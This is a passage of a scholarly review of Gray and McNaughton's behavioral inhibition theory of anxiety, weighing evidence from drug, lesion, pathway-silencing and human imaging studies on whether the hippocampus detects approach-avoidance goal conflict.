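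It is also uncertain how far risk assessment depends on the hippocampus. McNaughton and Corr describe an experiment in which rats assessed risk in a place where they had received avoidable shocks. The experimenters stained the brain for c-fos, a marker of recently active cells, and found increases in parts of the periaqueductal grey and the hypothalamus, but not in the hippocampal and septal areas that strongly influence the hypothalamus. McNaughton and Corr reply that the BIS has several levels, and that moderate activity for two goals within the periaqueductal grey might be enough to produce simple risk assessment. This reply fits the hierarchy, but it means that sniffing and stretching alone don't show that the hippocampal comparator is active.

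### The route out of the hippocampus

The proposed route for interruption and attention starts in the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampal formation, and continues to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain that helps turn motivation into action. A signal there could interrupt the motor program under way.

The nucleus accumbens also connects, through the ventral pallidum, to the reticular nucleus of the thalamus, which regulates the flow of sensory information to the cortex. Gray and colleagues argued in 1997 that activity along this path should lift inhibition from nearly all sensory processing. One signal from the subiculum could then stop the animal and make it more attentive at the same time. Gray and McNaughton say only that the two outputs are "perhaps" achieved in this way, because the argument is based on how the structures connect, not on measurements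 of the whole sequence during a conflict.

The bias would have to return to other kinds of goals by other routes. In learned blinking, for instance, the subiculum can influence the cerebellum through the retrosplenial cortex, at the back of the brain, and a group of brainstem nuclei. Animals with damage to the retrosplenial cortex keep blinking at the old signal after a swap, much as animals with hippocampal damage do.

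The connections from the amygdala to the hippocampus are stronger than those in the opposite direction, as expected if the amygdala sends the hippocampus copies of defensive goals that may conflict with each other or with goals from elsewhere. Gray and McNaughton also use this anatomy to argue against a popular alternative, in which the hippocampus sends the amygdala information about what kind of place the animal is in and the amygdala then produces fear. That alternative would require strong connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala.

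Later work describes a more complex circuit. In McNaughton and Corr's 2018 review, signals travel from the amygdala to the medial prefrontal cortex, either directly or through the ventral hippocampus, the part of the hippocampus most closely linked to anxiety. The review also describes a separate group of ventral hippocampal cells that connect to the lateral septum and reduce anxious behavior, perhaps as negative feedback. Such feedback could limit a loop that repeatedly amplifies avoidance.

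### What theta rhythm is supposed to do

The theta rhythm coordinates the structures of the BIS. McNaughton and Corr describe it as common to the whole system, and every anti-anxiety drug tested so far alters it. If theta ran at eight cycles a second and each turn of the loop took one cycle, the conflict in the table would last half a second.

Theta can occur without conflict. *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models* (2022) describes it as necessary but not sufficient for processing goal conflict, and as present even when the hippocampus has no functional output. An animal in "just checking" mode can therefore show a strong theta rhythm. The prefrontal cortex has its own theta rhythms, which synchronize with the hippocampal rhythm both during risk assessment and when an animal detects something new. To identify conflict from theta, an experimenter has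 to compare conditions that differ in conflict and as little else as possible.

The role of theta may also differ between stages. Communication between the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex depends on synchronized theta, but McNaughton and Corr note that the rhythm may relate more to the approach or withdrawal that follows risk assessment than to risk assessment itself.

Serotonin and noradrenaline affect the system more diffusely, because the small groups of cells that release them send fibers to much of the brain. They are therefore better suited to carrying a general signal than detailed information about a goal. *Ascending modulatory systems*, another appendix to the 2000 book, concludes that their main effect on the septo-hippocampal system is to make signals stand out more from background activity. The same chemicals can have opposite effects elsewhere in the defensive network,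 which may be one reason it is hard to link a drug that acts on them to a single step of the mechanism.

### The prefrontal cortex from 2000 to 2024

In 2000, Gray and McNaughton placed the hippocampus and the posterior cingulate cortex in a hierarchy for approaching danger. They placed the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, above the amygdala in a parallel hierarchy for avoiding danger. The third edition of *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety* simplifies many details and has a separate chapter on the prefrontal cortex.

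McNaughton and Corr had been moving in this direction between the editions. In their 2018 scheme, each of the three systems extends from the midbrain up to its own part of the orbital frontal cortex, just above the eyes. Within the BIS, the periaqueductal grey and hypothalamus control simple risk assessment, the hippocampus controls risk aversion, and the posterior cingulate and orbital frontal cortex control increasingly complex rumination. McNaughton and Corr keep this arrangement, in a more symmetrical form, in *The non-human perspective on the neurobiology of temperament, personality, and psychopathology*.

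In the 2000 account, the hippocampus is the central conflict detector, and other areas mostly supply goals and receive its biasing signals. In the later scheme, activity can start at any level and spread in both directions. A conflict between two long-term plans might start in the prefrontal cortex and end because of something the person sees, while a sudden danger might start activity in the midbrain that leads to planning. This change makes the theory more realistic for people but harder to test, because damage to the hippocampus need not abolish every response to conflict.

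### Conflict monitoring in the anterior cingulate

In another well-known theory from cognitive neuroscience, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the anterior cingulate cortex monitors conflict among thoughts and possible actions and recruits other brain areas to increase control when it detects any. Like the hippocampal comparator, this mechanism detects conflict, and other parts of the brain settle it.

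The two theories differ in what counts as a conflict. Someone who has to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green has two competing responses but only one goal, to give the right answer. This conflict should activate the anterior cingulate but not the BIS. Gray and McNaughton make the same point with mirror drawing, in which people trace a shape while seeing their hand only in a mirror. They must constantly correct their movements, but they have no second goal, and the task does not depend on the hippocampus.

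In Botvinick's theory, more control helps a person carry out the task despite a distracting response, whereas the BIS gives more weight to bad outcomes and so tends to move the person away from the task. Gray and McNaughton connect the anterior cingulate with avoidance, including a parent's repeated checking on a toddler. Successful checking need not cause much anxiety, but if something prevents it, the parent may be in conflict and become anxious.

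Amodio, Master and colleagues (2007) argued in *Neurocognitive components of the behavioral inhibition and activation systems* that the BIS detects conflict partly through the anterior cingulate. They analyzed data from 40 students and recent graduates who pressed a key for one letter and withheld the response for another. The first letter appeared on 80 percent of 500 trials, so pressing became a habit. When people have to withhold a habitual response, an electrical signal called the N2 appears about a quarter of a second after the letter. Other studies had traced this signal to the anterior cingulate. Scores on Carver and White's BIS scale were uniquely related to the N2.

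The result supports a link between the scale and the detection of conflict, but not necessarily goal conflict. Participants gained or lost nothing important by pressing the key, and the scale mixes fear with anxiety. Worrying about mistakes is one of the items on the scale, and a person who does so might also pay closer attention to the rare letter.

The two mechanisms may be separable by timing. *Right frontal anxiolytic-sensitive EEG 'theta' rhythm in the stop-signal task* (2021) distinguishes goal conflict, which occurs before a choice, from outcome conflict, which occurs when people detect an error after responding. It links goal conflict to the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping, and outcome conflict to theta near the midline of the scalp, which probably comes from the anterior cingulate.

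This division is imprecise. Midline theta has also appeared before risky choices, where it was stronger in people with higher trait anxiety and weaker in those who wore a crash helmet during the task. In *Increases in theta CSD power and coherence during a calibrated stop-signal task*, Lockhart, Moore and colleagues (2019) compared high and low goal conflict in 34 people and found that the only increase in power was in theta over the middle of the frontal scalp. *Rhythmic activity in resting-state EEG predicts trait anxiety* (2025) reports that people with higher BIS scores have more frontal midline theta even at rest with their eyes open.

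## Evidence from drugs and brain lesions in animals

Gray and McNaughton place the core of the behavioral inhibition system (BIS) in the septum and hippocampus largely by comparing the effects of anxiolytic drugs with the effects of damage to these structures. If both change performance on the same tasks and spare it on the same others, the drugs probably work by weakening the septo-hippocampal system, directly or indirectly. One shared effect would be weak evidence, since a drug and a lesion can disrupt the same task for different reasons. Many matches are less likely to be a coincidence, especially if they include tasks that neither treatment affects.

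*Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, another appendix to the 2000 book, makes this comparison. Most of the lesions were large and also cut nerve fibers that only passed through the damaged area, so Gray and McNaughton look for effects that septal and hippocampal damage have in common. The two structures are closely connected, so their lesions should have similar effects, but the anatomy gave no reason to expect the same effects from the drugs. Most of the evidence that the drugs do match the lesions came after Gray first proposed the link in 1970.

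The table below combines this review with *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs* and McNaughton's 2011 summary. It lists the newer drugs (mainly buspirone and related drugs) separately because the evidence for them is weaker.

| Task | Older anxiolytics | Newer anxiolytics | Septal or hippocampal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to food that is always there | No change | Little change at low doses | No consistent change |
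| One-way active avoidance | No change | Worse in some experiments | No clear change (hippocampal); worse (large septal) |
| Passive avoidance | Worse | Mixed, often weak | Worse |
| Two-way active avoidance | Better | Buspirone untested by 2000 | Better |
| Giving up when food stops coming | Slower | Untested by 2000 | Slower |
| Responding to one signal and not to another shown separately | Worse | Worse, in a narrow range of doses | Worse (hippocampal); mixed (septal) |
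| Finding a hidden platform in a pool | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Extra startle after a signal for shock | Less (benzodiazepines) | Less (buspirone) | No change (hippocampal) |

### Why two-way avoidance matters most

In two-way active avoidance, a rat must move back and forth between two compartments that are alternately dangerous. Anxiolytics improve performance by making the rat less reluctant to return to the compartment it left. Septal and hippocampal lesions also improve performance. This is the most telling similarity between the drugs and the lesions, because sleepiness, forgetfulness and most kinds of brain damage should make rats perform worse.

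Gray and McNaughton count 51 reports of the improvement after septal lesions alone, and hippocampal lesions also produce it reliably. It is smaller if the rats learned the task before surgery or if darkness signals which compartment is safe. Damage to the amygdala makes performance worse.

The lesioned rats may cross between compartments more often simply because they are more active. Both lesions increase movement in this apparatus, though not in a running wheel. But a general urge to run should also improve one-way avoidance, and neither the older drugs nor hippocampal lesions reliably improve it. This evidence against the activity explanation is not decisive, because rats usually learn the one-way task quickly and have little room to improve.

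A larger gap is that Gray and McNaughton knew of no test of buspirone on two-way avoidance. They found it hard to predict what such a test would show, because buspirone had given mixed results on the other avoidance tasks. The best evidence for the match therefore comes from the older drugs.

### Where the match fails

Gray and McNaughton identify aggression as the main mismatch between the effects of the drugs and the lesions. When experimenters provoke fighting without shock, both lesions usually reduce it, but low doses of the older drugs can increase it. The drugs also lower arousal, which the lesions don't appear to do.

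The drug and lesion results also differ on the step-down task. Chlordiazepoxide weakened restraint only when the rat could not escape the shock, whereas hippocampal lesions weaken it only when the rat can. Septal lesions weaken it in both versions, which Gray and McNaughton attribute to the animals' overreaction to stimulation. That may explain why the two lesions differ, but not why the drug and hippocampal lesions weaken restraint in opposite versions of the task.

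Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues objected in 1994 to the method of tallying experiments, because a single valid counterexample can matter more than the majority of results. Gray and McNaughton agree in principle, and try to explain the exceptions through differences in procedure. For example, hippocampal lesions usually don't affect a choice between two stimuli shown together, but about a third of experiments found an impairment. In most of these, the animals had an earlier habit or preference that favored the wrong answer, so the task contained a conflict that the experimenter had not intended. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

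A 1994 experiment by Okaichi and Okaichi avoids this weakness because the experimenters trained the competing habit themselves. They put rats in a running wheel after cutting the fornix, a bundle of fibers that connects the hippocampus with the septum and other regions. The rats learned normally to avoid shock by running or by staying still. Only those that first learned to run and then had to stay still showed a deficit, and it was temporary. Gray and McNaughton attribute this deficit to the conflict with the old habit, but Okaichi and Okaichi attributed their results to whether a task had a spatial element.

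### Memory, space and looking before choosing

Most neuroscientists associate the hippocampus with memory and navigation. On that view, a rat with hippocampal damage may return to a dangerous place because it has forgotten the danger or cannot tell where it is. The standard test of navigation is the water maze, a pool with a platform just below the surface. The rat starts from a different point on each trial and has to learn where the platform is. Hippocampal lesions severely impair this learning.

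Gray and McNaughton reply that anxiolytics impair navigation in the water maze too. Drugged rats take shorter routes to the platform as training goes on, so they are learning something. But when the experimenter removes the platform, they swim straight through the place where it was, while undrugged rats circle there. The same drugs leave many simpler kinds of learning intact, which is evidence against a general loss of memory.

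Gray and McNaughton argue that rats with fornix damage have trouble in mazes because they fail to suppress competing routes. In a 1990 experiment by Eichenbaum and colleagues, rats with this damage learned the water maze almost normally if they always started from the same point, and a later test showed that they were using spatial cues. McDonald and White found in 1995 that, in a maze with arms radiating from a center, fornix damage impaired the choice between a food arm and an empty arm only when the two were next to each other. Both results fit a failure to resolve conflict between similar alternatives. However, a rat with an imprecise sense of place would also confuse neighboring arms, so the second result is consistent with both theories.

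Hu and Amsel (1995) measured a more direct sign of conflict by counting how often rats turned their heads between a brighter and a darker stimulus before choosing one. Psychologists call this behavior *vicarious trial and error*. Undamaged rats did it often while they were learning and less as they mastered the task. Rats with hippocampal lesions did little of it throughout, and they also chose less accurately.

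The theory predicts this if the hippocampus keeps an animal gathering information while it is undecided. Memory loss could also explain why the rats stopped looking, if they could no longer recall what each stimulus led to. A 1972 experiment by David Olton makes this explanation less likely, at least for some tasks. His lesioned rats kept going to the same side whatever was there, but they took different amounts of time to respond to the right and wrong stimuli. Apparently they had learned the difference but could not use it to stop themselves when the wrong stimulus was there.

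Later studies with more selective lesions showed that different parts of the hippocampus contribute to anxiety and spatial memory. In a 2004 report, David Bannerman and colleagues used toxins to kill cells in either the dorsal or the ventral hippocampus of rats. Ventral lesions reduced signs of anxiety in four tests: eating unfamiliar food, exploring a black-and-white box, entering increasingly exposed alleys, and interacting with another rat. Dorsal lesions had no effect on these tests, although they do impair spatial memory. *Arbitration of Approach-Avoidance Conflict by Ventral Hippocampus* (2020) describes other experiments in which ventral lesions made rodents less averse to open places without harming their memory for places or contexts.

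These results answer the objection that lesioned animals seem less anxious only because they forget. They are also a problem for Gray and McNaughton, who explain both anxiety and memory with one mechanism. If the whole hippocampus detects conflict between goals, dorsal damage should have some effect on anxiety. Gray and McNaughton could suppose that the ventral part compares goals that involve danger and the dorsal part compares goals that involve places, but they would then need separate evidence that both parts make the same kind of comparison.

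### The amygdala

In an influential 1994 model, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed that the amygdala controls both fear and anxiety, while the hippocampus only supplies information about the surroundings. Phillips and LeDoux found support for this in rats that had received shocks after a tone. Hippocampal lesions reduced how much the rats froze in the place where they had been shocked, but not how much they froze in response to the tone.

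A 1997 experiment by McNish and colleagues suggests a different interpretation. Hippocampal lesions again reduced freezing in the place, but the same rats still startled more strongly there. They evidently knew that the place was dangerous and had lost only the suppression of movement.

Drug injections also separate the roles of the septum and the amygdala. In 1994, Pesold and Treit injected the benzodiazepine midazolam into one or the other in rats. Injections into the septum made rats enter the open arms of an elevated plus maze more often but did not make them touch an electrified probe more. Injections into the amygdala made them touch the probe more but did not increase their entries into the open arms. The plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, so a rat's curiosity about the open arms conflicts with the danger of entering them, whereas it has little reason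 to touch the probe. The results therefore fit Gray and McNaughton's distinction between conflict and simple avoidance.

Some of the evidence fits the theory less well. Selden and colleagues reported in 1991 that hippocampal lesions disrupted avoidance of a dangerous place but not the suppression of punished drinking, while amygdala lesions did the reverse. Punished drinking is a clear approach-avoidance conflict, so the theory predicts that hippocampal damage should affect it. Other experiments did find this effect, but it is evidently not reliable.

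McNaughton objects that LeDoux's model ignores the evidence linking anxiolytics to the hippocampus. He adds that the hippocampus is evolutionarily too old to be at the top of a processing hierarchy. The first objection is fair, but the second is weak because an old structure can still handle complex information.

Gray and McNaughton concede part of LeDoux's case. Benzodiazepines and buspirone reduce the increase in startle caused by a signal for shock, but hippocampal lesions do not, so Gray and McNaughton attribute this drug effect to the amygdala. Independent evidence supports this, so the explanation is not merely ad hoc. But if the drugs act on both the amygdala and the hippocampus, a drug's effect on anxiety does not by itself show that the hippocampus is involved.

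### Buspirone and imipramine

Buspirone reduces anxiety in patients, yet experimenters often find no effect in the elevated plus maze or in the social interaction test, which measures how much two rats interact in a strange or brightly lit place. Imipramine, an antidepressant that Gray and McNaughton also count as an anxiolytic, has no effect in either test. Either these tests are poor measures of anxiety, or the drugs have other effects that mask their effect on anxiety, or the drugs don't share an action on the BIS.

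Gray and McNaughton's best reply is that most animals in these experiments received a single dose, whereas patients take these drugs for weeks before they improve. With repeated doses, newer drugs have increased behavior that punishment had suppressed, and buspirone has had effects in the plus maze. Repeated doses also turn imipramine's apparent increase in anxiety into a decrease. This reply isn't ad hoc, because it follows from how the drugs work in patients.

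Repeated dosing does not remove every failure, however. When rats used to a large reward suddenly receive a small one, they perform worse than rats that have always received the small one. The older drugs reduce this effect, but the newer drugs do not, whether given once or repeatedly. *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs* calls the result surprising and offers no explanation. Repeated doses of imipramine also fail to reduce the extra startle after a signal for shock, and the suggestion that a higher dose might work is ad hoc.

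A second reply is that buspirone releases corticosterone, a stress hormone that may cancel the drug's effect on anxiety. Some evidence supports this. When McNaughton and colleagues held the hormone constant, buspirone acted more like a benzodiazepine on a task in which food was available only after a fixed interval. Gray and McNaughton acknowledge that applying the same explanation to the plus maze and the social interaction test is speculative, but they propose checking it by testing rats without adrenal glands.

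Other replies are harder to test. In several tasks, buspirone works only within a narrow range of doses, and Gray and McNaughton suppose that side effects interfere at higher doses. But in the water maze, its effect grows steadily with the dose. Their explanation is ad hoc without a rule for predicting in which tasks side effects should interfere. It is also ad hoc to explain the different effects of buspirone and a closely related drug in the plus maze by subtle differences in serotonin receptors between brain areas.

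### The theta-frequency assay

Buspirone affects the electrical activity of the hippocampus much more consistently than it affects behavior. Experimenters measure the effect on the hippocampus by stimulating a rat's brainstem, which produces a theta rhythm in the hippocampus, and then checking whether the drug slows the rhythm.

McNaughton and Sedgwick reported in 1978 that barbiturates and benzodiazepines slowed theta, while the sedating drugs chlorpromazine and haloperidol did not. McNaughton's laboratory later found the same slowing with alcohol, buspirone and the antidepressants imipramine and fluoxetine, but not with non-anxiolytic drugs that block acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine or noradrenaline. In his 2011 review, McNaughton states that theta slowing, used as a test for anxiolytic drugs, had produced no false positives or false negatives, and that its predictions for three new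 classes of drug had been correct. This record is better than that of any of the behavioral tests, although much of the evidence comes from his own laboratory.

*Frequency matters* (2023) extends the method to freely moving rodents. Theta frequency normally rises as an animal runs faster, so the experimenters estimated the frequency at zero speed. Pregabalin, which reduces anxiety in people, lowered this value. An ordinary open-field test did not detect the drug's effect, since the animals stayed as close to the walls as before.

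*Frequency matters* allows for the possibility that slowing of hippocampal theta predicts which drugs work without being the reason they work. The medial septum drives hippocampal theta, so if theta is essential for suppressing punished behavior, damage to the medial septum should release that behavior. *Dissecting the septo-hippocampal syndrome* reports that damage to the lateral septum has this effect but damage to the medial septum does not. However, Bannerman and colleagues found that medial septal lesions reduced anxiety in three other tests. Losing theta may also have different effects from slowing it.

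*Anxious and Nonanxious Mice Show Similar Hippocampal Sensory Evoked Oscillations* (2015) gives another reason for caution, since strains of mice that differed in anxiety had similar oscillations. But the mice were under anesthesia, so the experiment could not show how their brains respond during a conflict.

Genetic evidence indicates more directly where the older drugs act. In *Modulation of anxiety and fear via distinct intrahippocampal circuits* (2016), experimenters deleted one component of the GABA-A receptor, which benzodiazepines act on, from single regions of the mouse hippocampus. Strengthening the action of these receptors reduced anxiety in normal mice and in mice lacking the component in region CA1, but not in mice lacking it in region CA3 or the dentate gyrus. This supports Gray and McNaughton's inference better than evidence that drugs and lesions affect the same tasks, because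 the experimenters removed the drug's target and left the rest of the hippocampus in place.

The closest evidence for the newer drugs comes from tandospirone, a relative of buspirone. Kataoka and colleagues found in 1991 that it increased punished drinking in rats by acting directly on the dorsal hippocampus. This supports a hippocampal site of action, but destroying the dorsal hippocampus had no effect on anxiety in Bannerman and colleagues' tests.

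### Silencing single pathways

Lesions remove a whole region, including cells that may have opposite functions. Since about 2010, experimenters have been able to silence or activate a single connection between two regions. One method uses a virus to give chosen cells an artificial receptor. The experimenter then briefly silences the connection by infusing a drug that acts on this receptor at the far end of the cells' fibers.

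Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, used this method in male rats. The rats learned that one set of cues in a maze signaled sugar, another signaled a mild shock, and a third signaled nothing. In the test, one arm contained both the sugar and shock cues, and another contained the neutral cues. Control rats divided their time about equally between the two arms, which showed that approach and avoidance were balanced. The theory requires this balance, but many older experiments did not check for it.

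When Yeates and colleagues silenced the connection from ventral CA3 to the lateral septum, rats strongly preferred the conflict arm. The reported statistics imply a very large difference, about 1.8 standard deviations, between the 11 treated rats and the 10 controls. The treated rats reacted normally to the sugar cues alone and to the shock cues alone. They also bit a food pellet sooner than controls in an unfamiliar arena but not in a familiar cage. Gray and McNaughton predict this pattern, and a general loss of fear or increase in appetite would not produce it. Yeates and colleagues could not tell whether the treatment had strengthened approach or weakened avoidance, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that the BIS changes only the negative side of the conflict.

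A second connection, from ventral CA1 to another part of the lateral septum, had a less specific role. Silencing it made rats spend more time in both arms, including the neutral one, and take longer to start eating in the unfamiliar arena.

The same laboratory then found a connection with the opposite effect. Patterson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens shell circuit regulates approach decisions*, silenced the path from ventral CA1 to the nucleus accumbens in 17 rats and compared them with 17 controls, using both sexes. The treated rats hesitated longer in the center of the maze, looked back and forth between the arms more before entering one, and retreated more often. The treatment accounted for 17 to 20 percent of the variance in these measures. It did not change the rats' choices when only the sugar cues or only the shock cues were present.

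This result fits the theory poorly in two ways. First, Gray and colleagues had proposed that hippocampal signals to the nucleus accumbens interrupt behavior, so silencing a path of this kind should reduce hesitation. Their path started in the subiculum rather than in CA1, however, so the result may not bear directly on their proposal. Second, in the theory the hippocampus resolves conflicts by giving more weight to bad outcomes, but Patterson and colleagues conclude that this path favors approach. The path may help end conflicts. Damage to the whole hippocampus reduced looking back and forth in Hu and Amsel's rats, whereas silencing this one output increased it, which supports a division of labor.

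Experiments in mice have mostly used light to control neurons and measured exploration of open places. *Preclinical and clinical evidence on the approach-avoidance conflict evaluation* (Rusconi, Rossetti and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of them. Silencing the input from the amygdala to the ventral hippocampus made mice explore the open arms of the plus maze more, and activating it made them explore less. *An Amygdala‐hippocampus Circuit for Endocannabinoid Modulation of Anxiety Avoidance* (2025) reports the same effect of silencing, with the light on for the middle three minutes of a nine-minute test. Silencing the output from the ventral hippocampus to the medial prefrontal cortex also increased exploration, while activating the output to the lateral hypothalamus reduced it.

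These results support the existence of a path from the amygdala through the hippocampus to areas that control behavior. They don't confirm Gray and McNaughton's idea that the amygdala sends copies of goals, because a simple danger signal would have the same effect. The tests also don't measure approach and avoidance separately, so a mouse that explores more may be less afraid or more curious.

A further problem is that neither Yeates and colleagues nor Patterson and colleagues found any change in behavior in the plus maze, even though their treatments clearly affected conflict between learned cues. The kind of cue also matters. In *Male rodent perirhinal cortex, but not ventral hippocampus, inhibition induces approach bias* (2023), objects signaled the good and bad outcomes. Silencing ventral CA3 in nine rats, with six controls, did not change how they handled the conflict. A sample this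 small could miss a modest effect, but probably not one as large as Yeates and colleagues found. Silencing the perirhinal cortex, a neighboring area important for recognizing objects, did move rats toward approach.

The pathway experiments fit better with several circuits for different kinds of conflict, some of them outside the hippocampus, than with one general signal from the hippocampus. For example, *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict* (2026) concerns a route from the cortex to the striatum that controls whether an animal holds back from a reward when danger threatens. But damage to the hippocampus does make monkeys more willing to take a reward near a possible predator, according to *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (2025), a study of people with similar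 damage.

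## Evidence from people

Most experiments on conflict in people use winning money or game points as the reward and losing them as the threat, because experimenters cannot shock people as Miller shocked his rats. The best known of these experiments uses a computer game that copies features of the rodent tests.

### The predator game

Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, had players collect tokens on a grid while a predator slept in one corner. If the predator woke and caught the player, the player lost every token from that round. The opposite corner was safe, but a player who stayed there collected nothing. The three predators had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of catching the player, and players learned by experience which frame color identified which predator. The experimenters paid players according to their results in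 ten randomly chosen rounds.

Three groups of healthy volunteers (24, 25 and 19 people) played versions of the game. They kept farther away from the more dangerous predators and collected tokens more slowly when one was present. These differences grew during a round, as players had more tokens to lose. But late in a round, players behaved much the same with the middle predator as with the most dangerous one.

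The third group played in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Activity in the left anterior hippocampus, the human counterpart of the rodent ventral hippocampus, increased with the threat level, even after Bach and colleagues allowed for the player's position, speed, distance from the predator and number of tokens. It was not related to how far away players stayed on average or how long they spent in the safe corner, but it was higher in people who thought the predators more likely to catch them. Bach and colleagues concluded that the anterior hippocampus monitors threat.

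They also tested seven patients with epilepsy and scarring of the hippocampus, and 12 healthy controls who were friends or relatives of patients. The patients spent less time in the safe corner than the controls did, and this difference grew as a round went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96 percent of the time and the controls 72 percent. The patients moved at a normal speed, and overall they judged the danger about as well as the controls did, so neither restlessness nor forgetting easily explains their behavior.

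Bach and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. The patients may have had slight damage to the amygdala, and all were taking antiepileptic drugs, which might reduce anxiety. The game also had no condition in which players faced the predator with nothing to gain, so a general loss of caution would look the same as a failure to handle conflict.

### Damage that matters only in conflict

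A later experiment included conditions without conflict. *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* compared eight people with hippocampal damage, seven of them after autoimmune brain inflammation, with 25 healthy controls. The patients' amygdalas were of normal size on average. Participants first learned that approaching some images won points and approaching others lost them. They then chose whether to approach or avoid pairs of these images. In a third of the trials, one image was good and the other bad, and approaching the pair was equally likely to win or lose points.

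The two groups learned the images equally well and behaved alike when both images were good or both were bad. When one was good and the other bad, the patients chose to approach about 19 percentage points more often than the controls. The difference was the same for pictures of objects and of scenes, so it did not depend on the role of the hippocampus in spatial memory.

The groups did not differ on two tests of conflict between responses, including one in which people named the color of a word's letters. Such conflicts should not activate the behavioral inhibition system (BIS). Together, these results are the best human evidence for a process specific to conflict between goals. However, the mixed pairs were also the only ones with an uncertain outcome, so the damage may have changed how people respond to uncertainty.

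The experimenters also fitted a model that treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for approach and one for avoidance, and the person chooses when it reaches either one. With mixed pairs, the controls' totals moved quickly toward avoidance, while the patients' totals hardly moved in either direction on average. The patients also needed less evidence to decide. Gray and McNaughton would expect the first difference if the hippocampus gives more weight to bad outcomes, and the second if it delays a choice during conflict. But the patients' totals also started closer to approach, which the theory does not explain, because the patients had not yet seen which kind of pair was coming and so there was no conflict.

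Reaction times support the theory less clearly. Compared with the other pairs, mixed pairs slowed the controls by about 0.9 seconds and the patients by about 0.6 seconds. If the BIS causes this hesitation, damage to the hippocampus should reduce it. The patients did slow less than the controls, but the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

People do not always hesitate in these tasks. In *A reverse translational approach to quantify approach-avoidance conflict in humans* (2011), Aupperle, Sullivan and colleagues had 95 students move a figure along a runway. One end offered points but made an unpleasant picture and sound more likely, while the other offered no points but made a pleasant picture and sound more likely. The students moved closer to the unpleasant end when it offered more points. Offering points did not slow them down, and the men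 were faster when the unpleasant end offered four or six. Scores for trait anxiety, the general tendency to be anxious, did not predict how far the students approached. The points earned only a picture of a ribbon, so the approach side of the conflict may have been too weak to activate the BIS.

### Threat, avoidance or conflict

The lesion experiments suggest that people need the hippocampus to hold back normally in a conflict, but they do not show what the hippocampus signals. In *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict* (2016), Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tried to find out with a gambling task that did not involve moving through space.

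On each trial, people saw up to 12 tokens, and the background color indicated how likely it was that a bomb lay in one of 12 places. They could accept the gamble, reject it or explore. Accepting won 10 pence per token if no token hid the bomb, and lost £1.20 if one did. Exploring cost 20 pence and showed whether the bomb was under half of the tokens. More tokens raised both the possible winnings and the chance that one of them hid the bomb. With six tokens and a 50 percent chance of a bomb, for example, the chance that a token hid it was 25 percent, so accepting won 15 pence on average. If a bomb was certain, the chance rose to 50 percent and accepting lost 30 pence on average.

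A control condition used the same displays but asked people to guess whether a token hid the bomb. A correct guess won money and a wrong guess cost nothing, so people had to work out the same probabilities without the threat of loss. Loh and colleagues trained 39 people, selected those who learned the task best, and analyzed scans from 20 of them over 1,296 trials each.

The lower part of the anterior hippocampus was more active when people rejected a gamble than when they explored one. It showed no such increase in the control condition when people guessed that there was a bomb. The increase on the left side was larger in people with higher trait anxiety (correlation of 0.54). Loh and colleagues concluded that this area helps people avoid a possible loss.

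Loh and colleagues found that exploring activated frontal, parietal and striatal areas but not the hippocampus, even when they compared exploring under threat with exploring in the control condition. This counts against Gray and McNaughton's claim that the hippocampus starts risk assessment during a conflict, although paying to look under some tokens is a very mild form of risk assessment.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that the hippocampus detects conflict. People were more likely to explore when they were less certain whether a token hid the bomb, and on many of those trials accepting and rejecting were probably close in value. A conflict detector should be most active on such trials, but the hippocampus was less active than when people rejected gambles. The upper part of the anterior hippocampus responded to the values of the options, and more strongly under threat of loss.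 However, its activity rose as the chosen option's advantage over the alternative grew, whereas a conflict signal should be strongest when the two are close in value.

Gray and McNaughton could reply that in their theory the hippocampus keeps adding negative bias until the animal withdraws, so its output during conflict would be highest on trials that end in rejection. This fits the theory, but it makes a conflict signal hard to distinguish from a signal to avoid.

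An earlier scanning experiment by O'Neil and colleagues gave a different result. As Loh and colleagues describe it, one area of the hippocampus responded to images that combined good and bad value, whether people then approached or avoided them. Loh and colleagues point out that their experiment had about ten times as many trials. The smaller number of trials may explain why O'Neil and colleagues found no link with avoidance, but not why the mixed images activated the hippocampus when people approached them. A second hippocampal area in the earlier experiment was active when people approached, with or without conflict. Loh and colleagues suggest that this activity reflected the expectation of reward.

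These experiments leave three possibilities: the anterior hippocampus may signal the level of threat, the decision to avoid, or conflict. To separate them, an experimenter could vary the reward and the threat independently, over ranges wide enough to include trials where approach clearly wins and trials where avoidance clearly wins. The three possibilities predict different patterns:

| What the hippocampus signals | Threat increases, reward fixed | Reward increases, threat fixed |
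|---|---|---|
| Threat level | Activity rises | No change |
| Avoidance | Activity rises | Activity falls |
| Conflict | Activity rises, then falls | Activity rises, then falls |

Bach and colleagues varied only the threat. If even their most dangerous predator did not clearly outweigh the tokens, conflict and threat would have increased together, and all three signals would have looked the same. Abivardi, Khemka and Bach (2020), in *Hippocampal Representation of Threat Features and Behavior*, separated the probability of a threat from its size in a version of the predator game. In 20 people, activity in the anterior hippocampus followed avoidance more closely than it followed the threat's probability or size. This supports Loh and colleagues' interpretation over Bach and colleagues' earlier one.

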